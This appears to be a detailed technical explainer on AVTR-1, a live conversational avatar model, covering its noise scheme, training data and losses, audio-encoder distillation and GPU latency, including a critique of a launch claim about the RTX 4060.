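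The formula also never includes a prediction that uses both voices at once. It adds the effects of the avatar's speech and the user's speech as if they were independent, apart from whatever the gate has already done. DyStream does include a joint prediction, with a weight of 1.0, and gives 0.5 each to predictions from the avatar's voice, the user's voice and the portrait. This seems better suited to moments when the combination matters, such as when a user starts laughing before the avatar has finished telling a joke. Nobody has tested whether it makes a visible difference.

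### Smooth noise

If the starting noise for each frame were independent, neighbouring frames would begin in unrelated places and the network would have to remove the jitter. AVTR-1 makes each frame's noise resemble the previous frame's. The method, called progressive noise, comes from Ge, Nah and colleagues' *Preserve Your Own Correlation* (2023), a paper on generating video:

$$\epsilon_i = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}\,\epsilon_{i-1} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}\,z_i$$

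The noise for frame $i$ mixes the previous frame's noise with a fresh random number $z_i$. The parameter $\alpha$ controls the proportions, and the square roots keep the spread of the noise constant. Avaturn uses $\alpha = 2$, so the formula multiplies the old noise by 0.894 and the fresh number by 0.447.

The noise in neighbouring frames therefore has a correlation of 0.89. The formula in *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input* (2026) gives a correlation of about 0.57 after five frames and 0.06 after one second. The renderer saves each chunk's last frame of noise and continues from it in the next chunk, so the noise does not jump every 200 milliseconds.

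The same paper lists results from the original video experiments, in which a model generated the pixels for short clips of people doing things like playing sports. Progressive noise lowered the Fréchet Video Distance, a statistical measure of how far generated videos are from real ones, from 567 to 340. The benefit for 42 facial coordinates could be larger or smaller.

Avaturn also truncates the noise, keeping every value between −1.2 and 1.2. This limit is tight, since about 23% of values drawn from a standard bell curve would fall outside it, or roughly 10 of the 42 numbers in a typical frame.

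The renderer restricts the fresh random number instead of clipping the values, because clipping would disturb the correlation between frames. If a coordinate's previous noise was 1.1, the carried-over part is 0.98, and the fresh number has to be below about 0.48 to keep the total under 1.2. If the previous noise was 0, the fresh number can be anything between about −2.7 and 2.7.

Without truncation, Kravtsov and colleagues saw faces that stretched too far and heads that turned too much. Their example frames with truncation look calmer. They call the remaining motion natural, but they don't report measurements of how much variety truncation removes. It probably removes some, because a model that never starts from unusual noise should produce fewer unusual movements, such as the way a real listener occasionally throws their head back.

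### What the inputs leave out

The motion generator has to base any emotional response on sound. It receives no emotion label, transcript or camera image of the user, and past motion and the photo don't show what the user is feeling now.

HuBERT's features reflect how a voice sounds as well as which speech sounds it is making, so a model could learn that a sudden rise in pitch often comes before raised eyebrows. This design could plausibly produce Sherman's launch example, a brow that lifts because the user sounded surprised.

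Messina describes an expression that follows changes in meaning, which is harder to reconcile with how the system works. The voice agent interprets the user's sentence but passes only audio to the rest of the system. If a user says "they're putting the dog down on Friday" in a flat voice, the voice agent may understand, but the face may not react until the reply begins in a gentle tone.

AVTR-1 has a bigger gap when the user is silent. It receives the same input whether the user is smiling, frowning, starting to cry or out of the room.

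*Avatar Forcing* (Ki, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes the other dyadic system in Avaturn's comparison, which takes the user's voice and, from a camera, their facial motion. When the researchers removed the facial input, the avatar went still whenever the user was silent, even if the user was smiling.

The measured difference was smaller than this suggests. Ki and colleagues scored how far the link between the user's and avatar's expressions differed from that in real conversations, with 0 being a perfect match. Adding the user's motion improved the score only from 0.052 to 0.042. A second round of training then lowered it to 0.003 by teaching the model to prefer real recordings over the output of a talking-head generator given only the avatar's voice. A camera clearly lets an avatar react to silent smiles, but most of the measured gain came from teaching the model to use its input.

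Chu and colleagues found that a person's facial motion correlates strongly with their own speech but only weakly with the other person's. Listeners blink, shift and glance around for reasons unrelated to the words they hear. Models trained directly on both voices therefore tend to produce a safe, stiff face whenever the avatar is silent.

To fix this, they first trained a model on facial motion without audio, so that it learned how faces move by themselves, and then added the two voices. It scored 4.3 on a measure of distance from real listeners' expressions, against 10.8 for an existing speech-driven model that they had adapted with a second audio input. AVTR-1 does something similar in a single round of training, where some samples contain only past motion. Guidance then uses the prediction from past motion alone as the baseline and adds the influence of the voices.

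### DyStream and Avatar Forcing

AVTR-1, DyStream and Avatar Forcing all use flow matching to generate a compact representation of motion, and a separate network to render the picture. They differ in how much motion they generate at a time and what they base it on.

| | AVTR-1 | DyStream | Avatar Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames generated together | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Motion numbers per frame | 42 | 512 | 512 |
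| Input from the user | Voice | Voice | Voice and facial motion |
| How sound reaches the motion | Separate attention for each voice | Added to the matching frame | Attention that merges both people into one signal |
| Steps from noise to motion | 4 | 5 | 10 |

DyStream divides the work between two networks. A 182-million-parameter Transformer processes the audio and earlier motion once per frame, and a simpler 80-million-parameter network turns noise into motion in five steps. The steps take little compute because only the smaller network runs at each one. AVTR-1 runs most of its network at every step, but each set of steps produces five frames.

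Chen and Liu also dropped attention for the sound and instead added each moment of audio to its matching video frame. This raised the frame rate from 22 to 29 and the lip-synchronisation score from 7.12 to 7.37. A narrow window of sound therefore seems to be enough for lip movement, and AVTR-1's attention over more than three seconds may be unnecessary.

In *Beyond Monologue*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a speaker's mouth has to match the sound of the moment, whereas a listener's reaction depends on tone and context over a longer stretch. In their view, frame-by-frame matching makes listeners rigid, and unrestricted attention makes the lips inaccurate. Their model, which generates whole frames, gives some parts of its attention a narrow view and others a wide one. AVTR-1 uses the same wide window for both voices, and the network learns which parts matter.

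The three systems also differ in how much future audio they use. Lips start moving towards a sound before it is audible, so a model with no future audio synchronises them poorly. DyStream scored 3.0 for lip synchronisation with no look-ahead, 6.0 with 20 milliseconds, 7.4 with 60 and 7.7 with 80, compared with 8.1 with unlimited future audio. Chen and Liu chose 60 milliseconds for the avatar's voice and none for the user's, because a listener reacts to sounds that have already happened. AVTR-1 uses 205 milliseconds for both. That looks like more than necessary given DyStream's results, but Chen and Liu redesigned their audio encoder to work with so little future audio, while Avaturn kept HuBERT's original structure.

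Avatar Forcing generates frames in blocks of ten, but Ki and colleagues also tested other block sizes. With blocks of five frames, the same as AVTR-1's, the delay fell from 0.5 to 0.3 seconds, but the Fréchet Video Distance worsened from 171 to 222 and the expression score from 0.003 to 0.012. Blocks of 25 frames gave the best video, with a distance of 156, but increased the delay to 1.5 seconds. AVTR-1's short blocks may also reduce its video quality, although past motion, smooth noise and its training should all help make the transitions between blocks less noticeable.

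All three build each prediction on the last, so they have to stop small errors from accumulating. In DyStream, the head gradually drifted from its position in the photo. Chen and Liu reduced this by giving the model one frame as an anchor. In training, they picked it at random from the last ten frames of the clip. When the model is in use, the anchor is always the original portrait. AVTR-1's reference has a similar role, as it provides every chunk with information about how the face looked in the photo.

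Ki and colleagues instead trained their model on histories with varying amounts of noise, so that it learned not to rely on a perfect history. When they tried clean histories, which AVTR-1 uses, the motion drifted over long sequences. To limit this drift, Avaturn trains AVTR-1 partly on its own imperfect predictions.

Avatar Forcing's motion generator appears to be about the same size as AVTR-1's, judging by its two files on Hugging Face. multimodalart's *AvatarForcing checkpoints (mirror)* lists the generator at 614 MB, which would be about 153 million parameters at four bytes each. According to the page, AvatarForcing, with no space, is an unrelated model by a different group.

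### Where the code came from

According to the model card, Avaturn first prototyped the motion generator from S2G-MDDiffusion, an open-source project from 2024 that generates videos of people gesturing as they speak. The company traces the code back further to EDGE, which generates dances to music, and to diffusion code by the developer known as lucidrains.

*Co-Speech Gesture Video Generation via Motion-Decoupled Diffusion Model* (2024) describes S2G-MDDiffusion, which, like AVTR-1, separates motion from appearance, uses a Transformer to generate the motion from speech, and then produces the video. But it uses diffusion instead of flow matching, and it animates a speaker from one voice, without a conversation partner.

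Avaturn writes on the model card that the released model has "diverged substantially" from the prototype, and the September design supports this. The second voice, the gate, the separate attention paths and the five-frame chunks all serve live conversation, which the gesture model did not attempt. Avaturn also dropped the hand movement that the gesture model could produce.

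## How the model was trained

Training AVTR-1 to learn how people listen required recordings that keep the listener's face on screen while someone else talks. Most video is a poor source because editors tend to cut to whoever is speaking. Kravtsov and colleagues began with 34,219 candidate videos and ended with 926 hours of unscripted conversation between two people.

### Choosing the videos

Human annotators did the most selective filtering. They kept 1,472 videos, about one in 23, totalling 1,370 hours. Each video had to contain at least one stretch in which exactly two visible people talked to each other, with both faces unobstructed and turned roughly towards the camera. The annotators rejected short-form videos, edited excerpts of videos they already had, and anything they were unsure about. The selected videos average 56 minutes, which suggests podcasts and long interviews, though Avaturn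 doesn't name the genre.

Software then removed another 444 hours, in four steps:

| Step | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| Scene detection | Scenes of at least five seconds, ignoring the first 90 seconds of each video |
| Two-person check | Stretches of at least five seconds in which every 25th frame shows exactly two people, with faces of at least 160 pixels at 1080p |
| Landmark check | Stretches of at least five seconds in which every frame has one face in the left half and one in the right, each located with reasonable confidence |
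| Motion check | One-second windows without implausible movement |

Cutting the first 90 seconds accounts for at most 37 of those hours. If the face detector in the two-person check doesn't find exactly two faces, for example because of pictures on the wall, a second detector looks for whole people instead.

The left-and-right rule suits a video call or two people in armchairs. It throws out every close-up, including good ones of somebody listening.

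For the motion check, the software calculates the speed and acceleration of each person's head and expression, and how quickly the acceleration changes. It combines these into a score for each frame, then excludes each high-scoring frame and the five frames on either side. This should catch tracking errors, such as a landmark that jumps from the lips to a microphone. It may also remove some real movements, such as a flinch of surprise, but Kravtsov and colleagues don't report how often.

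LivePortrait's motion extractor estimated the pose and expression of both people in every training frame. AVTR-1 learned to reproduce those estimates, so it couldn't learn any expression that the extractor missed.

### Two voices on one soundtrack

Kravtsov and colleagues separated the two voices with a pre-trained model from ClearerVoice-Studio, a speech-processing toolkit. The model takes the soundtrack and cropped videos of the two faces, and uses lip motion to match each voice to a face. If the person on the left closes their lips just as one voice reaches the "b" in "but", that voice is probably theirs.

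This method presumably works least well for sounds that barely move the lips, such as a listener's "mm-hm", which is the kind of feedback a listening avatar most needs to learn from.

Each time training uses a segment, it picks one of the two people at random as the target. That person's voice becomes self audio, and the other person's becomes other audio. The same segment can therefore teach the model to talk or to listen, depending on who is picked.

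### What the model is trained to minimise

Training repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce a total loss, which has four terms:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{velocity}} + L_{\text{direction}} + L_{\text{smooth}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{gate}}$$

**Velocity error.** The main term is the error in the velocity that flow matching predicts. Kravtsov and colleagues average the squared error separately for head rotation, brow, eyes and mouth, then add the four averages. Head rotation has only three of the 42 numbers, so a single average over all of them would give it a weight of 7%. Averaging by region gives it 25%, the same as the mouth.

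**Direction loss.** This term compares only the directions of the predicted and correct velocities, again by region. Suppose the correct velocity for two numbers is (0.6, 0.8). A prediction of (0.3, 0.4) has the right direction but half the length, so its direction loss is 0 even though its mean squared error is 0.125. A prediction of (0.8, 0.6) has a smaller mean squared error, 0.04, but its direction is off by 16 degrees, which gives a direction loss of 0.04.

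**Smoothness penalties.** For a quantity $x$, such as an eyebrow coordinate, the penalty is:

$$\|\Delta x\|^2 + \|\Delta^2 x\|^2 + \|\Delta^3 x\|^2$$

Here $\Delta x$ is the change from one frame to the next, $\Delta^2 x$ is the change in $\Delta x$, and $\Delta^3 x$ is the change in $\Delta^2 x$. Suppose the eyebrow rises steadily through 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. At the last frame the three differences are 0.1, 0 and 0, so the penalty is 0.01. If it instead stays at 0.1 for three frames and then jumps to 0.4, all three differences are 0.3 and the penalty is 0.27.

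The calculation includes the last three frames of the previous chunk. Without them, the model could produce five frames that flow smoothly within a chunk but jump from the end of the previous one, and the avatar would twitch five times a second.

Kravtsov and colleagues apply similar penalties to expression (weight 0.1), head rotation (100) and the resulting 3D keypoints (100). The weights of 100 look extreme partly because the quantities they multiply are tiny. A head that turns 20 degrees in a second moves only 0.014 radians per frame, which is about 0.0002 when squared.

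The $\Delta x$ part penalises all movement, even smooth movement, so it pushes the model towards stillness. In Avaturn's tests, AVTR-1's listeners move their heads less than real people do, although the limit on starting noise could also explain that.

**Gate supervision.** The last term teaches the audio gate to favour the speaker in frames where only one person is talking. It doesn't cover frames where both people talk at once, so the gate has to extrapolate from the single-speaker frames.

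Kravtsov and colleagues also use a technique called immiscible noise, which swaps the noise samples within each training batch so that they start closer to their target motions than under random pairing. Fewer of the paths from noise to motion should then cross, leaving less for the network to average.

### Learning to continue from its own output

During training, the model predicts each chunk from a history of real motion in the training videos, but in a live conversation that history consists of its own predictions. If one chunk leaves the mouth slightly too far open, the next chunk starts from a position that may not occur in any real recording, and the model may make a larger error. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. *PersonaLive! Expressive Portrait Image Animation for Live Streaming* (2025) lists exposure bias and error accumulation among the essential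 challenges for this kind of system.

Kravtsov and colleagues trained the model with a curriculum that gradually replaces real history with the model's own estimates. Each training example has 25 frames (one second) to predict, divided into five chunks. During the first epoch (one pass through the training data), the model always receives real history. In later epochs, its estimates replace the real chunks, starting at the end of the window and moving one chunk earlier each time.

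The table gives the example of chunk 5, which covers frames 21 to 25. Its 75-frame history includes chunks 1 to 4.

| Earliest chunk replaced | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Chunk 3 | Chunk 4 | Estimated frames in chunk 5's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Real | Real | Real | Real | 0 of 75 |
| Chunk 4 | Real | Real | Real | Estimate | 5 of 75 |
| Chunk 3 | Real | Real | Estimate | Estimate | 10 of 75 |
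| Chunk 2 | Real | Estimate | Estimate | Estimate | 15 of 75 |
| Chunk 1 | Estimate | Estimate | Estimate | Estimate | 20 of 75 |

Kravtsov and colleagues write that replacement starts with the final chunk. Taken literally, that would be chunk 5, but no later chunk in the window depends on chunk 5, so the first replacement that has any effect is that of chunk 4.

The gradual start makes sense because an untrained network's estimates are close to random, and there would be little to learn from continuing them.

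To get an estimate quickly, training skips the four steps that the live system uses and jumps straight to the end:

$$\hat{m} = m_t + (1-t)\,v$$

If an eyebrow coordinate is at 0.10 when $t = 0.6$ and the predicted velocity is 0.50, the estimate is 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.30. These estimates are much less accurate at $t = 0.1$, when the starting mixture is mostly noise, than at $t = 0.9$, when it is mostly real motion. The model therefore receives each chunk of history along with its $t$, which is set to 1 for real chunks, so it can learn to rely less on the poor estimates.

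Even at the end of the curriculum, at least 55 of the 75 history frames are real. After three seconds of live conversation, all 75 are the model's own predictions. The model was trained to continue from at most 0.8 seconds of its own motion, so the curriculum reduces exposure bias but doesn't remove it. Kravtsov and colleagues warn on the model card that subtle motion artifacts may appear during long monologues. They don't give a cause, but it could be accumulated errors.

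*AptAvatar*, another avatar model, uses a related method called history replay, which saves outputs from earlier versions of the model and uses them as history in training. AVTR-1's estimates come from its current version, so they reflect that version's errors.

### Why training leaves inputs out

Guidance needs predictions with some inputs missing, and a network always trained with the user's voice couldn't make sensible predictions without it. Replacing the voice with silence wouldn't solve this, because silence indicates that the user isn't talking.

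Training therefore drops inputs at random. It keeps self audio, other audio and the reference together for 45% of samples and drops all three for 15%. It also drops past motion from a quarter of samples, independently of the other inputs. About 11% of samples therefore have only past motion, which is the baseline for guidance. Another 34% have all four inputs, the most common combination in training. The live model never uses this combination, because guidance adds the other inputs one at a time. Training on all four together may still help the network learn which voice explains which movement, but Kravtsov and colleagues don't test other proportions.

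### Thirty-five hours on one chip

Kravtsov and colleagues trained the released motion generator for 200,000 steps, which took about 35 hours on a single NVIDIA GH200 data-centre chip. The released weights are a running average, updated at each step by combining 99.5% of the previous average with 0.5% of the new weights. This evens out fluctuations between steps.

The run was short partly because the network predicts 42 numbers per frame instead of a picture. Avaturn also shortened it by running the audio encoder over the full recordings once beforehand and saving the results, so training never had to process raw sound or video.

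The 35 hours therefore leave out most of the cost of making AVTR-1:

- Annotators had to assess 34,219 videos. Even at one minute each, that would take 570 hours.
- The final corpus contains about 83 million frames at 25 frames per second. Software had to find the landmarks of two people in each and estimate their motion, as well as separate the voices.
- Avaturn adapted the audio encoder to live use in a separate training run of about 200 epochs. Kravtsov and colleagues don't give its duration or hardware.
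- Other organisations had already trained HuBERT, LivePortrait, MODNet and the voice separator. HuBERT alone has about 300 million parameters, twice as many as the motion generator.

The figure does not include any failed experiments. It is still useful to a developer who has suitable data and wants to retrain the motion generator, since one rented chip would be enough.

HeyGen, a commercial avatar company, trains on a far larger scale. Its *Avatar V* report describes extracting more than 100 million training clips from 50 million raw videos and using thousands of GPUs. The model generates 1080p video, which is a much larger task than predicting head and facial motion.

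### The people in the videos

Avaturn hasn't named the sources of its private training corpus. Kravtsov and colleagues write on the model card that the corpus consists of "publicly available video content" showing people "in conversational and presentation settings". The September report describes only two-person conversations, and its filters would exclude video of a lone presenter, so the card may be loosely worded. Neither document gives the platform, the languages, the number of people or their demographics.

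Anyone can watch a "publicly available" video, but the people in it may not have agreed to help train an avatar, and its owner may not have licensed it for that purpose. Avaturn doesn't claim to have asked the people or the owners, and it describes no way for people to check whether they are in the corpus or have their recordings removed. The card tells users to get consent from anyone whose portrait or voice they use. In the launch post, Sherman describes the avatars as "license-cleared", but that applies only to the portraits in the package.

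The best argument in Avaturn's favour is that the motion generator learns very little about what anyone looks like. It trains on movement, sound features and the 129 face measurements, with no data on skin, hair or clothing, so it couldn't redraw a podcast guest's face. The card also states that the model does not memorise or retrieve training examples when it runs. It has no stored clips to retrieve, but Avaturn reports no test of whether it has memorised anything, such as one person's distinctive way of nodding.

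This argument addresses what the model could reveal, but people may also object to the use itself. Someone who agreed to a podcast interview may not have agreed to have software measure their face, isolate their voice and use their reactions to build a commercial product.

Consented data was available in Meta's Seamless Interaction dataset, from which Avaturn took its test conversations. The dataset contains more than 4,000 hours of paired conversation, over four times as much as AVTR-1's corpus. Agrawal, Akinyemi and colleagues (2025) report in *Seamless Interaction* that all participants signed a consent form and were paid. Moderators also had to ensure that accidentally disclosed personal details did not stay in the recordings. Most participants wore their own microphones, which would have made the two voices much easier to separate.

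The dataset that Agrawal and colleagues collected would have had drawbacks as training data. They recruited only adult native English speakers, in ten US cities, and gave them prompts to discuss. Online video covers more languages and settings. If Avaturn had trained on the whole dataset, it would also have needed other data for testing. Avaturn doesn't explain its choice of training data.

### Uneven performance

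Kravtsov and colleagues warn on the model card that online video over-represents certain languages, ages and ethnicities, and that AVTR-1 may work less well for everyone else. They give the example of lip synchronisation in languages whose speech sounds are rare in the training data, but don't name the languages.

The filters could make the imbalance worse. If the landmark detector assigns lower confidence scores to some faces, for example in poor light, the pipeline will discard more video of those people. The audio encoder also received extra English training, because Avaturn adapted it using English audiobooks alongside the conversation corpus.

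A developer can still make the avatar speak another language. When SergioGutierrez asked about Spanish in *What languages support?*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, the reply was that any language would work. The motion generator does accept any sound, but the reply included no measurements of how well the lips match the speech.

Research on other models suggests that the problem is real. *MultiTalk* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that lip synchronisation in 3D talking heads was worse in languages other than English, and that training on 420 hours of video in 20 languages helped significantly. *A Bridge from Audio to Video* (Su, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also attributes wrong mouth shapes and stiff expressions in other languages to training data that is mostly English.

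But their own results suggest that adding data may not be enough. They retrained three existing models on a new dataset of 12 languages and measured lip synchronisation with a standard score, on which higher is better and real video reached 8.91. Scores rose only slightly, from 4.06 to 4.19 for AniPortrait and from 7.45 to 7.47 for both Hallo2 and MEMO. Either the training data was not the main problem, or the score misses errors that a native speaker would notice.

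Su and colleagues also asked 300 people, 20 for each of 15 languages, to rank eight models. Participants only compared models within their own language, so the rankings show which model looked best in Thai, for example, but not whether the models looked worse in Thai than in English.

No published test appears to measure AVTR-1's performance by language, age, ethnicity or skin tone. Avaturn's own evaluation uses only English conversations, so it can't show differences between languages, and it doesn't break down results by demographic group. Such a test is feasible. *Polyglot* (2026), for example, evaluated facial-animation models in five individual languages and on a set of 20.

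The closest evidence on demographic groups comes from *FairTalking-Bench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used eight talking-head generators to animate 2,964 portraits balanced by race, gender and age. The generators included Ditto and FLOAT, which Avaturn uses for comparison, but not AVTR-1. The researchers then tested how well software could tell the fake videos from real ones. With nearly all the generators, accuracy was lowest for videos of Black people and highest for videos of white people.

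That result is about the detectors and doesn't show that any generator animates Black faces better or worse. Running AVTR-1 on all the portraits with the same audio and comparing lip synchronisation and image quality between groups would provide the figures missing from the model card.

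## Running the model live on one graphics card

Avaturn trained AVTR-1's motion generator on sound features from complete recordings. In a live call, the generator has only the sound so far and a fraction of a second of upcoming speech. The renderer also has to finish each 200 ms chunk of video within 200 ms, or playback will stall.

Avaturn retrained the audio encoder to deal with the missing sound. Whether the renderer is fast enough depends on the graphics card. The RTX 4060 is too slow, although Sherman seemed to promise in the launch post that it would work.

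### Why short pieces of sound cause trouble

AVTR-1 uses HuBERT, a speech network, as its audio encoder. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021, *HuBERT*) trained it by blanking out stretches of 200 ms or more in audiobook recordings and having it predict what kind of sound belonged there from the sound on both sides. Its features for any moment therefore depend on what comes afterwards as well as what came before. This helps with a recording, where the vowel after an unclear "t" can settle what the consonant was, but in a live call the vowel may not have arrived yet.

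To measure how much this matters, Kravtsov and colleagues gave the original HuBERT only a present window and compared its features with those it produced for the same window when given the full recording. The two sets differed by 30 to 60% in relative L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences divided by the sum of the absolute values of the full-recording features. For example, if three features are 2.0, −1.0 and 1.0 with the full recording but 1.5, −0.6 and 1.7 with the window alone, the differences add up to 1.6 and the full-recording values to 4.0 in absolute terms, so the error is 40%.

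A motion generator trained on features from full recordings would receive input unlike its training data when run live, so its lip movements could be worse even if it had learned its training task perfectly.

More sound would improve the features. Kravtsov and colleagues found that the improvement stops at about two seconds of past sound, and that the features get much worse with less than 400 ms of future sound. Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025) had found almost the same figures with a different method in *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*. They trained a simple classifier to recognise speech sounds from the features of a smaller version of HuBERT, then limited how much sound HuBERT received. The classifier got 11.9% of the sounds wrong with full recordings, 12.5% with 400 ms of future sound and unlimited past sound, and 13.7% with 400 ms of future sound and two seconds of past sound.

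To meet both requirements, a live avatar would have to process 2.6 seconds of sound per request (two seconds of past, 200 ms of present and 400 ms of future), about five times what AVTR-1 processes now. The longer look-ahead would also delay every reply by nearly 200 ms.

### Training a copy on short windows

Avaturn instead trained a copy of HuBERT to produce the full-recording features from only 525 ms of sound. This is called self-distillation, because one network serves as both teacher and student. The teacher is the original HuBERT, which processes the whole recording and never changes. The student starts with the same weights but receives only the short window, and training adjusts it to reduce the squared difference between the two:

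$$L_{\text{distill}} = \frac{1}{13 \times 1024}\sum_{i=1}^{13}\left\|h_i^{\text{chunk}} - h_i^{\text{full}}\right\|^2$$

Here $h_i^{\text{chunk}}$ is the student's list of 1,024 features for video frame $i$, $h_i^{\text{full}}$ is the teacher's, and the window covers 13 frames. The method needs no transcripts or labels, since the teacher's features serve as the targets. Avaturn froze the layers that process the raw sound wave and trained only the later ones, which combine information across time.

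Silence needed special treatment because in most conversations at least one of the two people is silent at any moment. Kravtsov and colleagues replaced 10% of the training windows with silence or very quiet noise and trained the student to match the teacher's features for a long silence. They also added faint noise to some of the speech. Avaturn warns on the model card that heavy background noise can cause subtle motion artifacts.

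Self-distillation cut the error for the 525 ms window from about 50% to 12%, but it's hard to say how the remaining error affects the avatar's face. Meng and colleagues found that HuBERT's features kept changing as they lengthened the window, even after the classifier's error rate had levelled off. Features can therefore shift somewhat without being mistaken for a different speech sound, so the error rate alone is a poor guide to how the lips will move.

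The direct test would be to run the same conversation through AVTR-1 with full-recording features and with the student's, then compare the lip movements. Kravtsov and colleagues don't report this comparison. They trained the motion generator only on the original HuBERT's features, so the live system still gives it input that differs slightly from its training data. They also don't say which frames have the largest errors. I suspect it's the last future frame, which has almost no sound after it.

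Other groups have changed the structure of speech encoders to make them work live. *FocalCodec-Stream* (2025), a speech-compression system, starts from WavLM, an encoder similar to HuBERT, converts parts of it so that they no longer use future sound, and distils them from the original in several stages. Avaturn could keep HuBERT's structure unchanged because AVTR-1 can still use 205 ms of future sound.

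### Where the extra five milliseconds come from

The 525 ms window has three parts:

| Part | Length | Video frames |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 120 ms | 3 |
| Present | 200 ms | 5 |
| Future | 205 ms | 5 |

At 40 ms per frame, 13 frames last only 520 ms. The other 5 ms are there because of how HuBERT divides up sound.

HuBERT produces a feature vector every 20 ms, or two per video frame, and AVTR-1 averages each pair. Thirteen frames therefore need 26 vectors. But each vector draws on 25 ms of sound, so neighbouring vectors overlap. At 16,000 samples per second, that is 400 samples for each vector, according to *wav2vec 2.0* (2020), the earlier speech model whose sound-processing layers HuBERT copies. Each vector starts 320 samples after the one before. For $L$ samples of sound, the number of vectors is:

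$$n = \left\lfloor\frac{L-400}{320}\right\rfloor + 1$$

The half-brackets mean rounding down. A 520 ms window has 8,320 samples, and (8,320 − 400) / 320 is 24.75, which rounds down to 24 and gives 25 vectors, so the last video frame would be missing one of its two vectors. A 525 ms window has 8,400 samples, for which the division gives exactly 25. That is the fewest samples from which HuBERT produces all 26 vectors.

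### Saving some features and recomputing others

The motion generator uses three seconds of past sound, but the encoder's window covers only 120 ms. The rest comes from features the renderer cached during earlier requests.

Consider 200 ms of speech, roughly the length of a short word. The table follows it through successive requests:

| Request | Position of the word | What the renderer does with its features |
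|---|---|---|
| 1 | Future window | Computes and uses them, then throws them away |
| 2 | Present window | Computes them again, uses them and saves them |
| 3 to 17 | Past | Reads the saved features |
| 18 | More than three seconds ago | No longer has them |

In request 1, the encoder has almost no sound from after the word. By request 2 it has another 205 ms, so computing the features again should make them more accurate. This matters because the generator will use the new features for the next three seconds.

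In request 3, the encoder receives the last 120 ms of the word again, as context for the sound that follows. The renderer discards the encoder's new output for that part because it already has the saved version.

Without the cache, the encoder would have to process all 3.4 seconds of audio from each voice for every request, more than six times as much as it does now.

### One request, engine by engine

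The released renderer uses TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for compiling neural networks into "engines" that run quickly on a particular kind of graphics processor. Each request runs seven engines in this order:

| Engine | Runs per request | What it processes |
|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder | 1 | Both voices together |
| Motion generator, input part | 1 | Sound features, past motion and face measurements |
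| Motion generator, decoder | 4 | All five frames, once per flow-matching step |
| Stitching network | 1 | All five frames together |
| Warping network | 1 | All five frames together |
| LivePortrait decoder | 5 | One frame at a time |
| MODNet | 5 | One frame at a time |

That makes 18 engine runs for a fifth of a second of video.

Kravtsov and colleagues run the last two engines one frame at a time "for performance reasons", although graphics processors usually process images more efficiently in batches. One benefit is that the renderer can send out the first frame while still drawing the other four.

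The engines do most of their arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 32-bit ones. The exceptions are the normalisation layers, which keep values within a sensible range and are more sensitive to rounding. Data stays on the graphics card as it passes from one engine to the next, so the card doesn't have to wait for the main processor between steps.

In the precompiled version on Hugging Face, the audio encoder is the largest engine, at 608 MB, and the motion decoder is next at 279 MB. The input part of the motion generator is 21 MB.

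### The state that travels with each request

To continue a conversation smoothly, the renderer needs to know what the avatar was just doing. Avaturn keeps this information in a small package called the session state. Its size follows from its contents:

| Contents | Numbers |
|---|---|
| 75 frames of motion, 42 numbers each | 3,150 |
| 75 frames of sound features, 1,024 for each voice | 153,600 |
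| 120 ms of raw sound from each voice | 3,840 |
| The last frame of noise | 42 |
| **Total** | **160,632** |

At four bytes per number, this comes to 0.64 MB, the figure Kravtsov and colleagues give. Nearly all of it is sound features. At the start of a call there is no history, so the renderer fills the motion part with 75 copies of the pose in the photo and the sound part with zeros.

When the streamer contacts the renderer over HTTP, it sends the state with each request because the renderer doesn't keep it between requests. The renderer then returns the updated state with the new frames.

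The renderer needs this state again 200 ms later, but handling it this way means that no conversation depends on one particular copy of the renderer. If one copy crashes, another could take the latest state and continue a movement, such as a nod, from the same point, as long as it had already processed the same portrait.

The drawback is that five requests a second carry about 3.2 MB (26 megabits) per second in each direction, before overhead. That is trivial inside one computer but could be a nuisance if the graphics card is in another building. A developer can avoid the transfers by running the renderer inside the same program as the code that calls it, which keeps the state on the card.

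### Which cards keep up

Kravtsov and colleagues timed complete requests on seven NVIDIA cards. The real-time factor is the 200 ms of video in a chunk divided by the time taken to produce it, so a card needs a factor of at least 1 to keep up. Time to first frame (TTFF) is the time until the first of the chunk's five frames is ready. The last column lists the times Avaturn published on the launch-day model card in May.

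| Card | TTFF | Request time | Real-time factor | Request time in May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L40S | 42 ms | 71 ms | 2.81 | Not listed (L40: 84 ms) |
| A100 | 54 ms | 91 ms | 2.20 | 91 ms |
| RTX 4060 Ti | 99 ms | 162 ms | 1.24 | 166 ms |
| RTX 3070 | 94 ms | 180 ms | 1.11 | 181 ms |
| L4 | Not given | 202 ms | 0.99 | 202 ms |
| RTX 3060 Ti | Not given | 207 ms | 0.97 | 206 ms |
| RTX 4060 | Not given | 232 ms | 0.86 | 232 ms |

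The software doesn't seem to have become faster over the summer. The L40 and L40S are different cards, so the drop from 84 to 71 ms is weak evidence of faster software. No other time changed by more than 4 ms.

Sherman promised "Sub-200ms end-to-end on one A100 or 4060" in the Product Hunt launch post. The RTX 4060 needs 232 ms just to generate each 200 ms chunk of video, so it falls another 32 ms behind with every chunk. A minute of video would take almost 70 seconds to produce, and the user would see repeated pauses.

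Sherman may have meant the 4060 Ti, which does pass. Even then, "end-to-end" would be wrong, because 162 ms leaves out the wait for sound and the delays from the voice agent and the network.

The correct figure for the 4060, 0.86, was on the same Product Hunt page, in a reply that gave the whole May table to a commenter who had asked which GPU was needed. Another reply said that "a decent gaming GPU is enough", which is true of the 4060 Ti and the 3070 but not of the 4060 or the 3060 Ti. The 80 to 90 ms that Avaturn quoted for generation matches the two fastest cards in the May table, which are both data-centre cards. The gaming cards that are fast enough to run the model live take about twice as long.

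A developer who owns a 4060 would have to cut 32 ms per chunk, perhaps by taking fewer flow-matching steps or by skipping MODNet and leaving the background in place. Kravtsov and colleagues don't report a time for each engine, so it's unclear whether either change would be enough.

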